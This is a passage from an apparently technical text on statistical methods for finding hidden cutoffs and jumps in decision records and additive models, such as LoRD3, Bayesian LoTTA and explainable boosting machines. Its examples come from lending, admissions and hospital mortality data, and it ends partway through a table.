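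This protects against noise but not against a bad background curve. If the true relationship bends in a way the polynomial can't follow, the real data will have regions of poor fit that the artificial data lack, and the search may mistake some of them for jumps.

Finally, LoRD3 applies two of the usual validity checks, discarding a neighborhood if a density test shows cases piling up on one side of the boundary or if another input also jumps there. An auditor looking for a rule might keep the neighborhoods that fail the density test, since mortgage applications also pile up just below the real limit of 50 percent.

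### What LoRD3 found

Herlands and colleagues first tried LoRD3 on records with known cutoffs, which they did not give to the program. In data on 2,606 students, those who scored below 215 on a math test received an educational intervention. LoRD3 searched using both age and test score as running variables. The highest ratios formed a strip around 215, and the ten best neighborhoods divided the students by score, not by age. This was an easy case because the rule was sharp, but the search also worked after the researchers randomly altered some of the treatment records.

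The rule was harder to find in records of 44,362 students at a Canadian university, which puts students on academic probation if their grades fall below a cutoff. The version of LoRD3 that compares odds picked out the right variable, the distance from the grade cutoff. The version that compares means also gave considerable weight to high school grades, which played no part in the rule.

The most interesting test used 2.2 million emergency department visits in five US states from 2002 to 2009. Using only the patient's age as input, the researchers searched separately for jumps in the shares of patients with private insurance and with no insurance. The strongest jump in both was at 23 years 3 months, and another was at 19. Insurance plans at the time let full-time students stay on their parents' policies until 23 and other children until 19, which is a good explanation for both jumps, although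 the higher estimate is three months past the cutoff.

Both searches also found a jump at 16 years 10 months, which Herlands and colleagues do not explain. Finding it in both adds limited support, since many people who lose private insurance become uninsured and the two shares tend to change together. The background curve was a single cubic fitted across all ages, so the large drops at 19 and 23 could have bent it and made it fit badly around 17. The randomization test would not reveal this error. An abrupt change in which teenagers visit emergency departments could also cause the jump. An auditor would need to find a matching insurance term or law before attributing the jump to a rule.

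LoRD3's accuracy fell in simulations as the number of possible running variables rose from one to ten. A shorter list of candidates would help, and *Mining Causality* (2024) proposes getting one by asking a language model to take the role of the decision-maker and name the eligibility criteria. This is quick, but it will probably work best for criteria that people have written about, which may not include silent rules.

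### Changepoint methods

With one running variable, the search resembles *changepoint detection*, which looks for places in a sequence where the average or spread changes persistently. Herlands and colleagues ran five such methods on the emergency data. The table groups each method's detected changes by age, in years rounded to one decimal place. Unless marked, an age or range applies to both the privately insured and uninsured shares.

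| Method | Near 17 | Near 19 | Near 23 | Other ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRD3 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 23.3 | 25.3 (private) |
| Binary segmentation | none | 19.1 | none | 18.0, 22.0 and 26.7 (private); 21.1, 24.4 and 27.1 (uninsured) |
| Student-t and Bartlett | 17.3 to 17.4 | none | none | none |
| Mann-Whitney and Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 16.9 to 17.3 | none | none | none |

Binary segmentation found the change at age 19 but missed the one at 23. It also reported changes at ages such as 21 and 24, possibly because many changepoint methods treat each segment as flat and so break a steady slope into steps. LoRD3 subtracts the slope first. In simulations with 1,000 cases each, it located large jumps more accurately than all five alternatives, although binary segmentation did equally well when the jumps were small.

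According to Herlands and colleagues, the other four methods seem to corroborate a discontinuity around age 17. But each method returned only one age, and none returned 19 or 23, the ages at which the insurance rules changed. If a curve changes over its whole range, a method that returns a single point may return one where the curve doesn't change abruptly.

Economists' structural-break models allow for slopes by fitting a line whose height or steepness can change at some value. *Detection of nonlinearity, discontinuity and interactions in generalized regression models* (Spuck, Schmid and Berger, 2023) uses such models to choose between a straight line, a step, a line with a jump and a line with a kink. Its algorithm compares how well each shape predicts cases left out of the fitting, and accepts a more complex shape only if it improves on the simpler one by more than one standard error.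 This helps an auditor distinguish a jump from a kink, but unlike LoRD3's randomization test, it doesn't directly control the chance of finding a false jump.

### Testing for a jump anywhere

Porter and Yu devised a test that doesn't scan candidate cutoffs at all. They fit a smooth curve to the outcomes and multiply together the residuals of every pair of nearby cases. Apart from a scaling factor, their statistic is:

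I = sum over all pairs i ≠ j of K((xᵢ − xⱼ)/h) · eᵢ · eⱼ

Here e is a residual and K is a weight that is zero for cases far apart. If there is no jump, the residuals of neighboring cases are unrelated, so the positive and negative products roughly cancel. Near a jump, the curve is too high or too low for a group of neighbors together, so most of their products are positive and the sum is large.

Porter and Yu use a *wild bootstrap* to decide how large the test statistic must be to indicate a jump. They multiply each residual by a random factor, either −0.618 with probability 0.724 or 1.618 with probability 0.276, and add the result back to the smooth curve. The factors average zero and preserve the typical size of each residual, so the artificial data have realistic noise but no jump. They repeat this many times and compare the real statistic, divided by its standard error, with those from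 the artificial data. Fitting the smooth curve with a wider bandwidth makes the same test sensitive to kinks.

If the test finds a jump, the analyst estimates the cutoff as the value where the squared estimated jump is largest. The error in the estimated cutoff shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases. The error in the jump's size shrinks much more slowly, so in large samples the analyst can estimate the size as though the cutoff were known. This theory assumes a continuous outcome. If the data contain only yes-or-no decisions, several values may tie for the largest squared jump.

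To find several cutoffs, an analyst can locate the largest jump, exclude the values around it and repeat the test on the rest. Porter and Yu warn that this procedure tends to find too many cutoffs, because each round adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Bayesian estimates of the cutoff

In smaller samples, uncertainty about the cutoff's location can matter a lot. Kowalska, van de Wiel and van der Pas (2024), in *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff*, treat the cutoff c as one more unknown quantity with a probability distribution:

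P(c | data) ∝ P(c) × P(data | c)

P(c) is the *prior*, the analyst's belief about the cutoff before seeing the data. P(data | c) is how probable the data would be if the cutoff were c, averaged over the possible curves on each side. Their product, rescaled to sum to 1, is the *posterior*, which gives the probability of each location after seeing the data. Estimates of the treatment's effect then average over all plausible cutoffs. The method, called LoTTA, uses both decisions and outcomes to locate the cutoff, because an effective treatment makes both jump there.

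A very flexible curve could rise steeply enough to look like a jump, so Kowalska and colleagues restrict the curve they fit to decisions. It can't fall as the score rises, it consists of two connected straight lines on each side of the cutoff, and by default it must jump by at least 20 percentage points there.

One study applied LoTTA to data from 6,819 patients in an HIV program in Hlabisa, South Africa. National guidelines allowed patients to start treatment immediately if their CD4 count, a measure of immune strength, was below 350 cells per microliter. The prior gave equal probability to every cutoff between 300 and 400. The posterior put the cutoff at 355, with a 95 percent interval from 354 to 358, though it is not known why doctors would have used 355. Ordinary local linear regression showed a jump in treatment of 19 percentage points at 350 and 26 points at 355. Earlier researchers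 had followed established good practice but accepted 350, apparently because a false cutoff so close to the real one also shows a jump.

LoTTA assumes that a cutoff exists, so it will report a location even if there is no cutoff. If the posterior for the jump's size is concentrated near the default minimum of 20 points, the cutoff may not exist. In the HIV data, the posterior peaked at 28 points, although its interval extended down to 20. The minimum could also cause LoTTA to miss weak rules, such as the one behind the 9-point jump in statin prescribing among British doctors.

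The method also assumes that everyone used the same cutoff. This may be false for the Dutch register of joint replacements, which motivated Kowalska and colleagues' work. Some Dutch hospitals use a patient's age to decide how to fix an artificial joint in place, and each hospital can choose its own cutoff. Researchers could not determine from the register which hospital had treated which patient.

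### Quotas and moving cutoffs

A quota makes the cutoff vary even within one institution. Suppose a clinic ranks applicants by a priority score and has 20 places a month. Each month 100 people apply, and their scores are consecutive whole numbers. In one month the scores run from 1 to 100, so the places go to people who score 81 or more. In another month they run from 2 to 101, and the cutoff is 82. If the lowest score takes each value from 1 to 12 once over twelve months, the cutoff takes each value from 81 to 92 once.

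| Score | Admitted when the cutoff is 83 (%) | Admitted when the cutoff is 90 (%) | Admitted, all twelve months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 83 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 86 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 89 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every month has a sharp cutoff, but the pooled data show a gradual ramp. The ramp is made up of twelve steps of about 8 points each, which ordinary noise would hide in real records.

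A model that receives only the score learns the ramp. It gives an applicant with a score of 86 a 50 percent chance of a place, although the month fully determined whether applicants with that score got one. An auditor who varied the score would see the model's output rise smoothly and might wrongly conclude that the clinic had used discretion.

Recentring restores the jump. The analyst replaces each score with its distance from that month's cutoff:

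distance = score − cutoff in the applicant's month

At a distance of −1, none of the twelve applicants got a place, and at 0 all twelve did. A flexible model given the month as well as the score could also learn the twelve cutoffs, but it could not use them to work out the cutoff for month thirteen. If it were given each applicant's rank within the month, it could learn the actual rule, which is to admit the top 20.

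Limited places produce moving cutoffs in university admissions in Chile, Croatia and Sweden. Altmejd and colleagues explain that Chilean universities publish the number of places in each program beforehand, and a central algorithm fills them according to students' scores and preferences. The lowest successful score becomes the cutoff. When Altmejd and colleagues searched for minimums at American colleges, they would have missed a college that worked this way, because they required the same threshold in five different years.

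### Pooling many cutoffs

Social scientists call a study with different cutoffs for different groups a *multi-cutoff design*. Cattaneo and colleagues distinguish it from a multi-score design, in which a case must clear cutoffs on two or more running variables. Researchers usually analyze multiple cutoffs by recentring and pooling the data. According to *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018), the pooled result is a weighted average of the effects at the separate cutoffs. A strong effect at one cutoff and none at another can therefore look like a moderate effect at both.

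Mountjoy used this approach on admissions to public universities in Texas, where he first had to find the cutoffs. He divided applications into about 700 groups by university, year, type of test and whether the applicant was in the top quarter of their high school class by grades. In each group, he estimated the jump in admissions at every test score and took the score with the largest jump as the cutoff. He excluded about a fifth of these cutoffs from the main analysis because they failed checks for manipulation or for differences between applicants, perhaps because applicants knew about them. With scores measured relative to the cutoff, the probability of admission jumped by 27 percentage points at the cutoff.

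Picking the largest jump in every group can create a pooled jump where none exists. Suppose 700 groups follow no rule, each has 20 independent candidate values, and every estimated jump has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The largest of 20 such estimates averages about 19 points, so recentring each group on the value with its largest jump would produce a pooled jump of about that size. The pooled estimate would also look extremely precise because there are so many groups.

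Porter and Yu's theory implies that this problem disappears in large samples, but Mountjoy notes that many of his groups have little statistical power, so some of the 27 points may come from selection. Where the cutoffs fall is better evidence of real rules. Some of the most important SAT cutoffs were at 700, 800, 900 and 1,000, although the search did not favor round numbers. We would expect this pattern if admissions offices chose convenient minimums, but not if the cutoffs were noise.

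### Bunching at limits and targets

*Bunching* is an excess of cases on one side of a limit or at a target. It appears in the number of cases at each value, whereas a jump appears in how people decide those cases. To measure it, analysts usually fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the limit, extend the curve across the limit, and subtract it from the actual counts:

excess cases = actual count near the limit − count predicted by the smooth curve

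*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studies bunching in English emergency departments. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 percent in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospital missed the target, and in 2011–12 hospitals that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, more than 10 percent of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit.

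The policy applied to the whole country, and there were no systematic records of waiting times from before it, so Gruber and colleagues had to estimate what waiting times would have been without it. They concluded that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also admitted more patients to the hospital, partly to meet the deadline. These results depend on the estimated curve, but a spike that large right before an official deadline is hard to explain except as a response to the deadline.

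The policy combined a cutoff of four hours with a quota of 95 percent. Managers, doctors and regulators told the researchers that hospitals cared mainly about the four hours and tried to get as many patients as possible through in time. The spike in waiting times is therefore evidence of the time limit but little evidence of the quota. An analyst could test for the quota by checking whether hospitals' weekly results bunched just above 95 percent.

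A model that predicts decisions from a case's characteristics does not reproduce bunching, because it learns what happens to cases with given values, not how common those values are. It could still learn a consequence of the deadline. For example, if its inputs included time since arrival, it might predict more hospital admissions shortly before four hours.

An auditor can also use monthly counts to distinguish a quota from a fixed cutoff. In the clinic example, a fixed cutoff of 86 would have admitted between 15 and 26 people a month, depending on who applied, while the quota admitted exactly 20 each month. A model that scores one applicant at a time contains no monthly totals, so the auditor would need the dated decisions to calculate them.

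## Additive models and jumps in their shape functions

An auditor who has a lender's model, and not only its records, can look for cutoffs in the model itself. An additive model is the easiest kind to search because it adds up separate curves, one for each input. For a yes-or-no outcome such as the denial of a loan, the total is on the log-odds scale:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

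Here p is the predicted probability of denial, x₁ to xₖ are the applicant's values on the k inputs, and β is a constant. Each curve f is the *shape function* of its input. Software usually shifts every curve to average zero over the training cases, so a positive value raises the predicted risk and a negative value lowers it. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues point out in *Neural Additive Models* (2020) that plots of these curves describe exactly how the model computes its predictions, whereas many explanations of complex models are approximations.

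Suppose the curve for the debt-to-income ratio is at −0.2 for a ratio of 49 percent and at +1.0 for 51 percent. Moving from 49 to 51 percent then multiplies any applicant's odds of denial by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The effect on the probability of denial depends on the other terms in the sum.

| Applicant | β plus all other curves | Predicted denial at 49% (%) | Predicted denial at 51% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
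| Strong credit history | −2.8 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| Weak credit history | −0.6 | 31.0 | 59.9 |

The same jump adds about 10 points for one applicant and 29 for the other, so it makes sense to compare jumps in log-odds.

With three or more possible outcomes, such as approved, denied and withdrawn, the model has a separate set of curves for each outcome, and a single curve can mislead. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows six three-outcome models whose curves look completely different but whose predictions are identical. Adding the same function to every outcome's curve changes no probability, so someone could add a jump at 620 to all three curves without changing any applicant's predictions. The paper provides a correction that makes the curves follow the probabilities.

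### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

Researchers who look for jumps often use the *explainable boosting machine*, which builds its curves out of small decision trees. The free software package InterpretML includes it. Training goes as follows:

1. The program sorts each input's values into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. The default in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* is at most 1,024 bins per input. From here on, the program treats all values in a bin alike.
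2. Every curve starts flat at zero. For each training case, the program calculates the residual, counting a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. If it predicted a 12 percent chance of denial, the residual is 0.88 if the lender denied the applicant and −0.12 if not.
3. The program fits a tiny tree to the residuals, using only the first input. A tree with two leaves cuts the range at one bin edge and assigns one value to each side.
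4. It adds a small fraction of the tree's values to the first input's curve. Zhang and colleagues used one hundredth.
5. It recalculates the residuals and does the same for the second input, then the third, and so on. After the last input it returns to the first, often for thousands of cycles, until its predictions for held-out cases stop improving.
6. It repeats the whole procedure on resampled data and averages the resulting curves. The spread among them provides error bands.

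Each tree changes the curve only slightly, but if denials jump at 50 percent, successive trees split there and their effects add up. If the true gap is 1.2 and each tree closes one hundredth of the remaining gap, the jump in the curve is 0.76 after 100 cycles and 1.14 after 300.

Since February 2024, InterpretML's default training has started with several hundred heavily smoothed rounds and included greedy steps, which update the curve for the input that helps most instead of the next in line. According to its documentation, both changes can alter the curves. Someone who tries to replicate a jump from an older paper may therefore get a different curve from the same data.

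### Which models keep a jump

A tree can represent a jump with a single cut. A cubic spline, the traditional choice for additive models, consists of curved pieces that join without a break, so it turns a jump into a slope. Liu (2024), in *FAST*, illustrates the difference with 12 years of daily car accident counts from New York City. Accidents fell abruptly in early 2020 because of the pandemic. A stepwise additive model shows this abrupt fall, while a smoothing spline fits a gradual decline.

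Neural networks can in principle fit abrupt steps, as Herlands and colleagues noted, but ordinary training may not find them. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced input values, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels at each value. A close fit to these data has to jump up or down at almost every point. A standard network with 1,024 hidden units still learned a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data, and so did a network with three hidden layers.

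Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the cause is these networks' bias toward smooth functions, which other researchers had already described. The difficulty disappeared when each training step used all the data instead of a small batch. The obstacle therefore lies in how people usually train networks, not in what a network can represent.

Their remedy is a different hidden unit:

h(x) = r(e^w × (x − b))

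Here w and b are numbers that training adjusts, and r is zero for negative values, rises for positive ones and levels off at a cap. A steep rise normally requires a very large weight, which training reaches slowly. With the exponential, w = 4 already gives a slope of about 55. Networks of these units fit the jagged data much better.

The test data were far more jagged than any lending rule, so the experiment does not prove that an ordinary network would miss one large jump at 50 percent. But the new units also produced visibly jumpier curves than standard units on records of intensive care patients, with about the same accuracy.

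Because the models are so similar in accuracy, auditors can't find the right curve by picking the most accurate model. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared additive models on ten data sets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Two kinds of boosted trees, a spline and a fused lasso all averaged between 86.4 and 86.6 percent. The fused lasso penalizes the total size of the steps in a curve, so it tends to keep large jumps and flatten small ones. In one set of hospital records, the trees showed a sharp drop and three smaller dips. The fused lasso kept only the drop, and the spline kept none of them.

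### Testing for jumps and reversals

A shape function built from trees has hundreds of small steps, most of them meaningless. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) defines two tests for finding the meaningful ones. The tests were developed for models of hospital deaths, but they work for any stepwise additive model.

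Let t₁, t₂, … be the thresholds where the curve steps, and let yⱼ be its height from tⱼ up to the next threshold. To test for a jump at tⱼ, the analyst replaces the curve between the two neighboring thresholds with a straight line:

line(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) × (x − tⱼ₋₁) ÷ (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

The test statistic is the difference between two log likelihoods:

T = log P(outcomes | stepped curve) − log P(outcomes | curve with the line)

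A large positive T means that the outcomes fit the step better than the line.

For example, suppose a model has thresholds at blood values of 4, 5 and 6. It predicts a 10 percent risk of death from 4 up to 5 and a 6 percent risk above that. Of 1,000 patients at 4.9, 100 die, and of 1,000 patients at 5.1, 60 die. The stepped curve matches these rates exactly, while the line predicts 8.0 and 7.6 percent. T is about 4.5, which means the outcomes are about 90 times as probable under the step as under the line. If the patients were instead at 4.1 and 5.9, with the same numbers of deaths, the line would predict 9.8 and 6.2 percent. T would fall to 0.06, and a slope would fit the data about as well as a jump. As in regression discontinuity, the evidence comes from cases close to the threshold.

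Lengerich and colleagues also give a shortcut for T, which sums the differences in log-odds, each with a plus or minus sign set by the patient's outcome. In a logistic model, this sum doesn't equal the difference in log likelihoods. With outcomes coded as +1 and −1, the shortcut would give about 20 in the first example instead of 4.5, so an auditor should compute both likelihoods in full.

T also uses only the cases in the two bins next to the threshold, whereas regression discontinuity would use cases from a wider band. MIMIC-II, a data set of about 24,500 intensive care stays used repeatedly in this research, would have about 24 patients in each of 1,024 bins. With 24 patients on each side instead of 1,000, the T of 4.5 would shrink to about 0.1. The test can therefore miss a real jump when the bins are very fine.

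The second test looks for reversals. It starts from the slope around each threshold:

sⱼ = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) ÷ (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

The formula in the paper has a misplaced subscript, but the numerator must be the difference between the heights at the thresholds on either side. The test then discards slopes of zero and applies changepoint detection to the signs of the others. If the heights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, the signs are plus, plus, minus, minus, and the reversal is at the peak. Because only the signs count, one extreme bin can't dominate the result, but tiny changes on a nearly flat stretch count as much as a steep climb.

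Lengerich and colleagues keep only peaks in risk. They discard valleys because many measurements have a healthy middle range, with higher risk on both sides. In mortgage lending, this rule would discard the valley in denial rates at middling debt ratios, whose left side García and Garriga attributed to selection. An auditor whose model predicts approval rather than denial would have to keep valleys instead, because a peak in denial is a valley in approval.

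### What counts as a large T

Lengerich and colleagues don't say how large T would get if there were no jump, and they don't correct for the number of thresholds tested. Training fit the step heights to the same outcomes used to compute T, and they don't refit the line, so the comparison favors the step. The number of thresholds can also be very large. MIMIC-II has 17 inputs, so with 1,023 bin edges each there would be more than 17,000 thresholds to test.

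They refit the model 100 times on resampled data and calculate a confidence interval for T. They acknowledge that sparse data can cause apparent jumps, and expect the refits to show where the curve is uncertain. The interval is useful, but it measures how much T varies between resamples, not how large T would be if there were no jump. A chance cluster of deaths just below a threshold will also appear in most of the resamples.

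The intervals can also be far too narrow. In InterpretML, each refit holds out 15 percent of the cases to decide when to stop training, so any two refits share most of their data. For a simple average, the standard deviation across refits that each leave out a random 15 percent is only about 0.42 times the true standard error.

Refitting a model on bootstrap samples, which draw cases with replacement, does not reliably measure its uncertainty. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, generated data from known additive models with 5 to 20 inputs and refitted the boosting machine on 250 bootstrap samples. The resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 29 to 51 percent of the time. These intervals were for the model's whole prediction, but error bands for individual curves come from the same refits.

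Fang and colleagues offer a modified boosting machine whose intervals came close to 95 percent in the same simulations and were about five to seven times as wide. Unfortunately, their theory assumes that no curve has a jump. It requires a fixed number L for which

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L × |a − b|

for all values a and b. If a and b approach a cutoff from opposite sides, the right-hand side shrinks to zero while the left-hand side stays as large as the jump. One of the curves in their simulations is in fact a step, but an average over the whole model doesn't reveal how well the intervals did near it.

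Standard significance tests on single bins can also be inaccurate. To test whether values are missing purely by chance, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, treat the bins as inputs to a logistic regression and divide a bin's height by its standard error. When chance was the only cause, a test at the 5 percent level should have had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The actual rate was 8 percent with 10 percent of the values missing, and 0.5 percent with 20 or 30 percent missing.

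An auditor could calibrate T with a version of LoRD3's randomization test, refitting the boosting machine to outcomes generated from a smooth additive model. A partial solution that takes less computation is to fit the curve to half the data and calculate T on the other half. This removes the advantage the step gets from being fitted to the same data used to calculate T, but it doesn't correct for testing thousands of thresholds.

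### Jumps that belong to one fit

Even if a test is well calibrated, the jump it detects may come from the fitting method rather than the data. Chang and colleagues tested this by keeping the inputs of real MIMIC-II patients and replacing the outcomes with artificial ones generated from a spline. The true curve for systolic blood pressure was therefore smooth, but the tree models still learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

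With the real outcomes, the trees had shown dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds, and they may be right. The spline had learned from the real outcomes and could have retained a gentle bump at those values, but the trees produced the abruptness in the experiment. The abruptness of the real dips at 175 and 225 is therefore weak evidence of a threshold without other support, such as treatment records.

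Chang and colleagues repeated the exercise with outcomes generated by several kinds of model and scored each algorithm from 0 to 100 on how well it recovered the true curves in its worst case. Averaged over six data sets, the fused lasso scored 54, another boosted-tree algorithm 52, the explainable boosting machine 38 and the spline 35. Trees show jumps better than splines do, but their curves are not necessarily more accurate overall. A jump that appears in both the trees and the fused lasso is more credible than one that appears in the trees alone.

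In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) take a more systematic approach. They study the set of all additive models that fit nearly as well as the best one, called a *Rashomon set*, rather than a handful of algorithms. With the bins fixed, a model is a list of bin heights. The good models form a roughly ellipsoidal region around the best list, so Zhong and colleagues approximate the region with an ellipsoid and draw models from it at random.

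They applied the method to a sudden dip in MIMIC-II, at a value of around 330 in the curve for a measure of how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Of 10,000 sampled models, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward jump. The bin held only about 0.012 percent of the data, which would be three patients out of 24,500.

The instability arises because a bin with very few patients barely affects the total loss. Suppose a model correctly gives the patients in a bin a 12 percent risk of death, and someone changes this to 50 percent. The average loss for those patients rises by about 0.33, but if they are 0.012 percent of the data, the loss for the whole data set rises by only 0.00004. If the best model's loss is 0.3 and the set admits any model within 1 percent of that, a tolerance that Zhong and colleagues use in several experiments, the permitted increase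 is 0.003. The predicted risk for this bin can therefore take almost any value. The same change to a bin with 5 percent of the data would raise the loss by about 0.016, which is more than the set permits.

The figure of 7,012 depends on the tolerance and on the shape of the region, so it does not mean that the dip has a 70 percent probability of being real. It may also describe a different jump from the best-known one in this curve. Chang and colleagues found a sharp drop at 332 in the same data set and traced it to missing values. Doctors seldom take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. A bin containing all those patients would hold far more than three, so Zhong and colleagues were probably looking at a nearly empty bin next to it, or had prepared the data differently.

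A genuine jump also does not have to appear in every good model. Over 24,500 patients, a tolerance of 1 percent amounts to about 74 units of log likelihood, whereas an ordinary significance test for one extra parameter needs a difference of only about 2. Models that predict almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how well they explain the data, and many of them could omit a real but modest rule.

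The set is more informative when an analyst uses it to check whether any good model lacks the jump. In a diabetes data set, the original curve for blood pressure jumps upward at around 60. Zhong and colleagues searched for a nearly equally good model whose curve never rises and found one in 0.04 seconds, so predictive accuracy alone gives no reason to believe in that jump. If the search had failed, the jump would have been much harder to dismiss as an accident of one fit.

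### Bin edges and correlated inputs

A tree can cut only at a bin edge, so the bins influence where jumps appear. Suppose a lender denies 10 percent of applicants with debt ratios below 50 percent and 40 percent of the rest. If one bin runs from 49 to 51, with equal numbers of applicants on each side of the cutoff, the model can give that bin only one value, about 25 percent. The curve then jumps from 10 to 25 percent at 49 and from 25 to 40 percent at 51, with no jump at the actual cutoff of 50.

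InterpretML has an option that moves bin edges to round numbers where possible. With this setting, jumps will tend to appear at round numbers whether or not people used those numbers as cutoffs. Supplying the edges by hand is better, with one at the suspected cutoff and others at placebo cutoffs. Terms for pairs of inputs need particular care because they have at most 64 bins per input by default. If a lender applies its debt limit only to applicants with low credit scores, part of the jump will be in one of these coarser terms.

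Gaps in the data can also look like thresholds. In a pneumonia data set that Chen and colleagues examined, the curve for heart rate is flat from 38 to 125, at a moderately raised risk. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, which includes every normal heart rate. Heart rate was missing for 91 percent of patients, and the data set coded these missing values as zero. The edges of the flat stretch probably reflect a habit of not writing down normal results rather than a treatment rule.

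Correlated inputs can also hide a real jump. In a dataset of house prices, Liu subtracted $20,000 from prices in every district with a median income above $40,000. Both the explainable boosting machine and FAST, Liu's stepwise method, showed the drop clearly. After Liu added ten artificial inputs correlated with income, FAST still showed the drop, but it became hard to see in the boosting machine.

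The boosting machine takes the inputs in turn and makes only a small correction each time, so correlated inputs share an effect. A $20,000 drop split evenly among eleven curves would be about $1,800 in each. FAST updates whichever input improves the fit most, which usually leaves the effect with the input that caused it. InterpretML's newer greedy steps may reduce the sharing, though Liu's explanation concerns the purely cyclic version. Liu also points out that someone could conceal a jump in a sensitive attribute's curve by adding inputs correlated with that attribute.

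## Treatment thresholds found in hospital mortality models

Hospital records provide the fullest evidence so far on whether jumps in a model come from human rules. Most models in this research predict whether a patient will die, so a treatment rule can affect their predictions only by changing who survives.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

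Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was very effective. Suppose that 20 percent of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care and 8 percent with intensive care, and that 95 percent get intensive care. Their death rate is then 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 20 = 8.6 percent, which is below the 11 percent for all patients in the records. As in the earlier hospital example, acting on the low prediction would mean withholding the care that made it low.

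The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they were more worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed, such as one that might arise if pregnant women also got unusually aggressive care. They chose logistic regression because people can read and change its weights, even though its AUC on one data set was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural networks.

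Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on another of the project's data sets, this one of 14,199 patients. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Lengerich and colleagues analyzed the same records and found that the odds of death were 20 percent lower with asthma, 18 percent lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30 percent lower with a history of chest pain.

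The treatment explanation for asthma is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, describes the explanation only as something researchers suspect. The treatment explanation for lung disease and chest pain was only a suspicion from the start.

### How a cutoff changes a risk curve

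Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so it has no cutoff. When treatment depends on a number, the same process can leave a jump or a reversal, as Lengerich and colleagues showed in a simulation. Let s(x) be the share of patients with a blood value of x who get the treatment. The death rate in the records is then:

observed risk(x) = s(x) × treated risk(x) + (1 − s(x)) × untreated risk(x)

They simulated treatments that flatten the risk, limit it, lower the blood value itself or help all patients equally. They combined each with strict adherence, where doctors always follow the cutoff, and with loose adherence, where the cutoff only guides them. The invented numbers below illustrate a treatment that flattens the risk. Under strict adherence, doctors treat every patient whose blood value is 5 or above. Under loose adherence, the share of patients they treat rises steadily from 0% at a value of 3 to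 100% at 7.

| Blood value | Untreated risk (%) | Treated risk (%) | Observed risk, strict (%) | Observed risk, loose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 7 | 28 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The best cutoff would be 3, where treatment starts to do more good than harm. The strict cutoff of 5 is too high, so observed risk climbs to almost 20 percent just below 5 and then drops to 12 percent. If clinicians follow the cutoff loosely, this jump becomes a reversal, with risk peaking at 5.

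If doctors strictly followed a cutoff of 3, observed risk would rise to 12 percent and stay there, with a kink but no jump. Badly placed cutoffs are therefore easier to find in a model of deaths than well-placed ones. A peak also doesn't mark a cutoff's exact location. If the share of patients treated rose from zero at 4 to 100 percent at 6, the peak would move to 4.5, although the halfway point would still be 5.

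An effective treatment lowers risk on the side of the cutoff where doctors give it, which is normally the sicker side. If risk jumps up on that side instead, there must be another explanation. For example, doctors may stop giving a treatment at that point, or the treatment may be harmful.

The simulation shows that treatment cutoffs can produce jumps and reversals. It doesn't rule out other causes, so each finding from real patients needs its own evidence.

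### Urea, blood pressure and age

The pneumonia records come from 78 hospitals in 23 US states, from July 1987 to December 1988. Lengerich and colleagues also used three releases of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston: MIMIC-II (24,509 stays), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540). The table lists their main findings, along with an earlier one from Agarwal and colleagues.

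| Input | Records | Shape of the risk curve | Matching treatment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Pneumonia, MIMIC | Steep rise, then a plateau from about 35 or 40 mg/dL | None shown |
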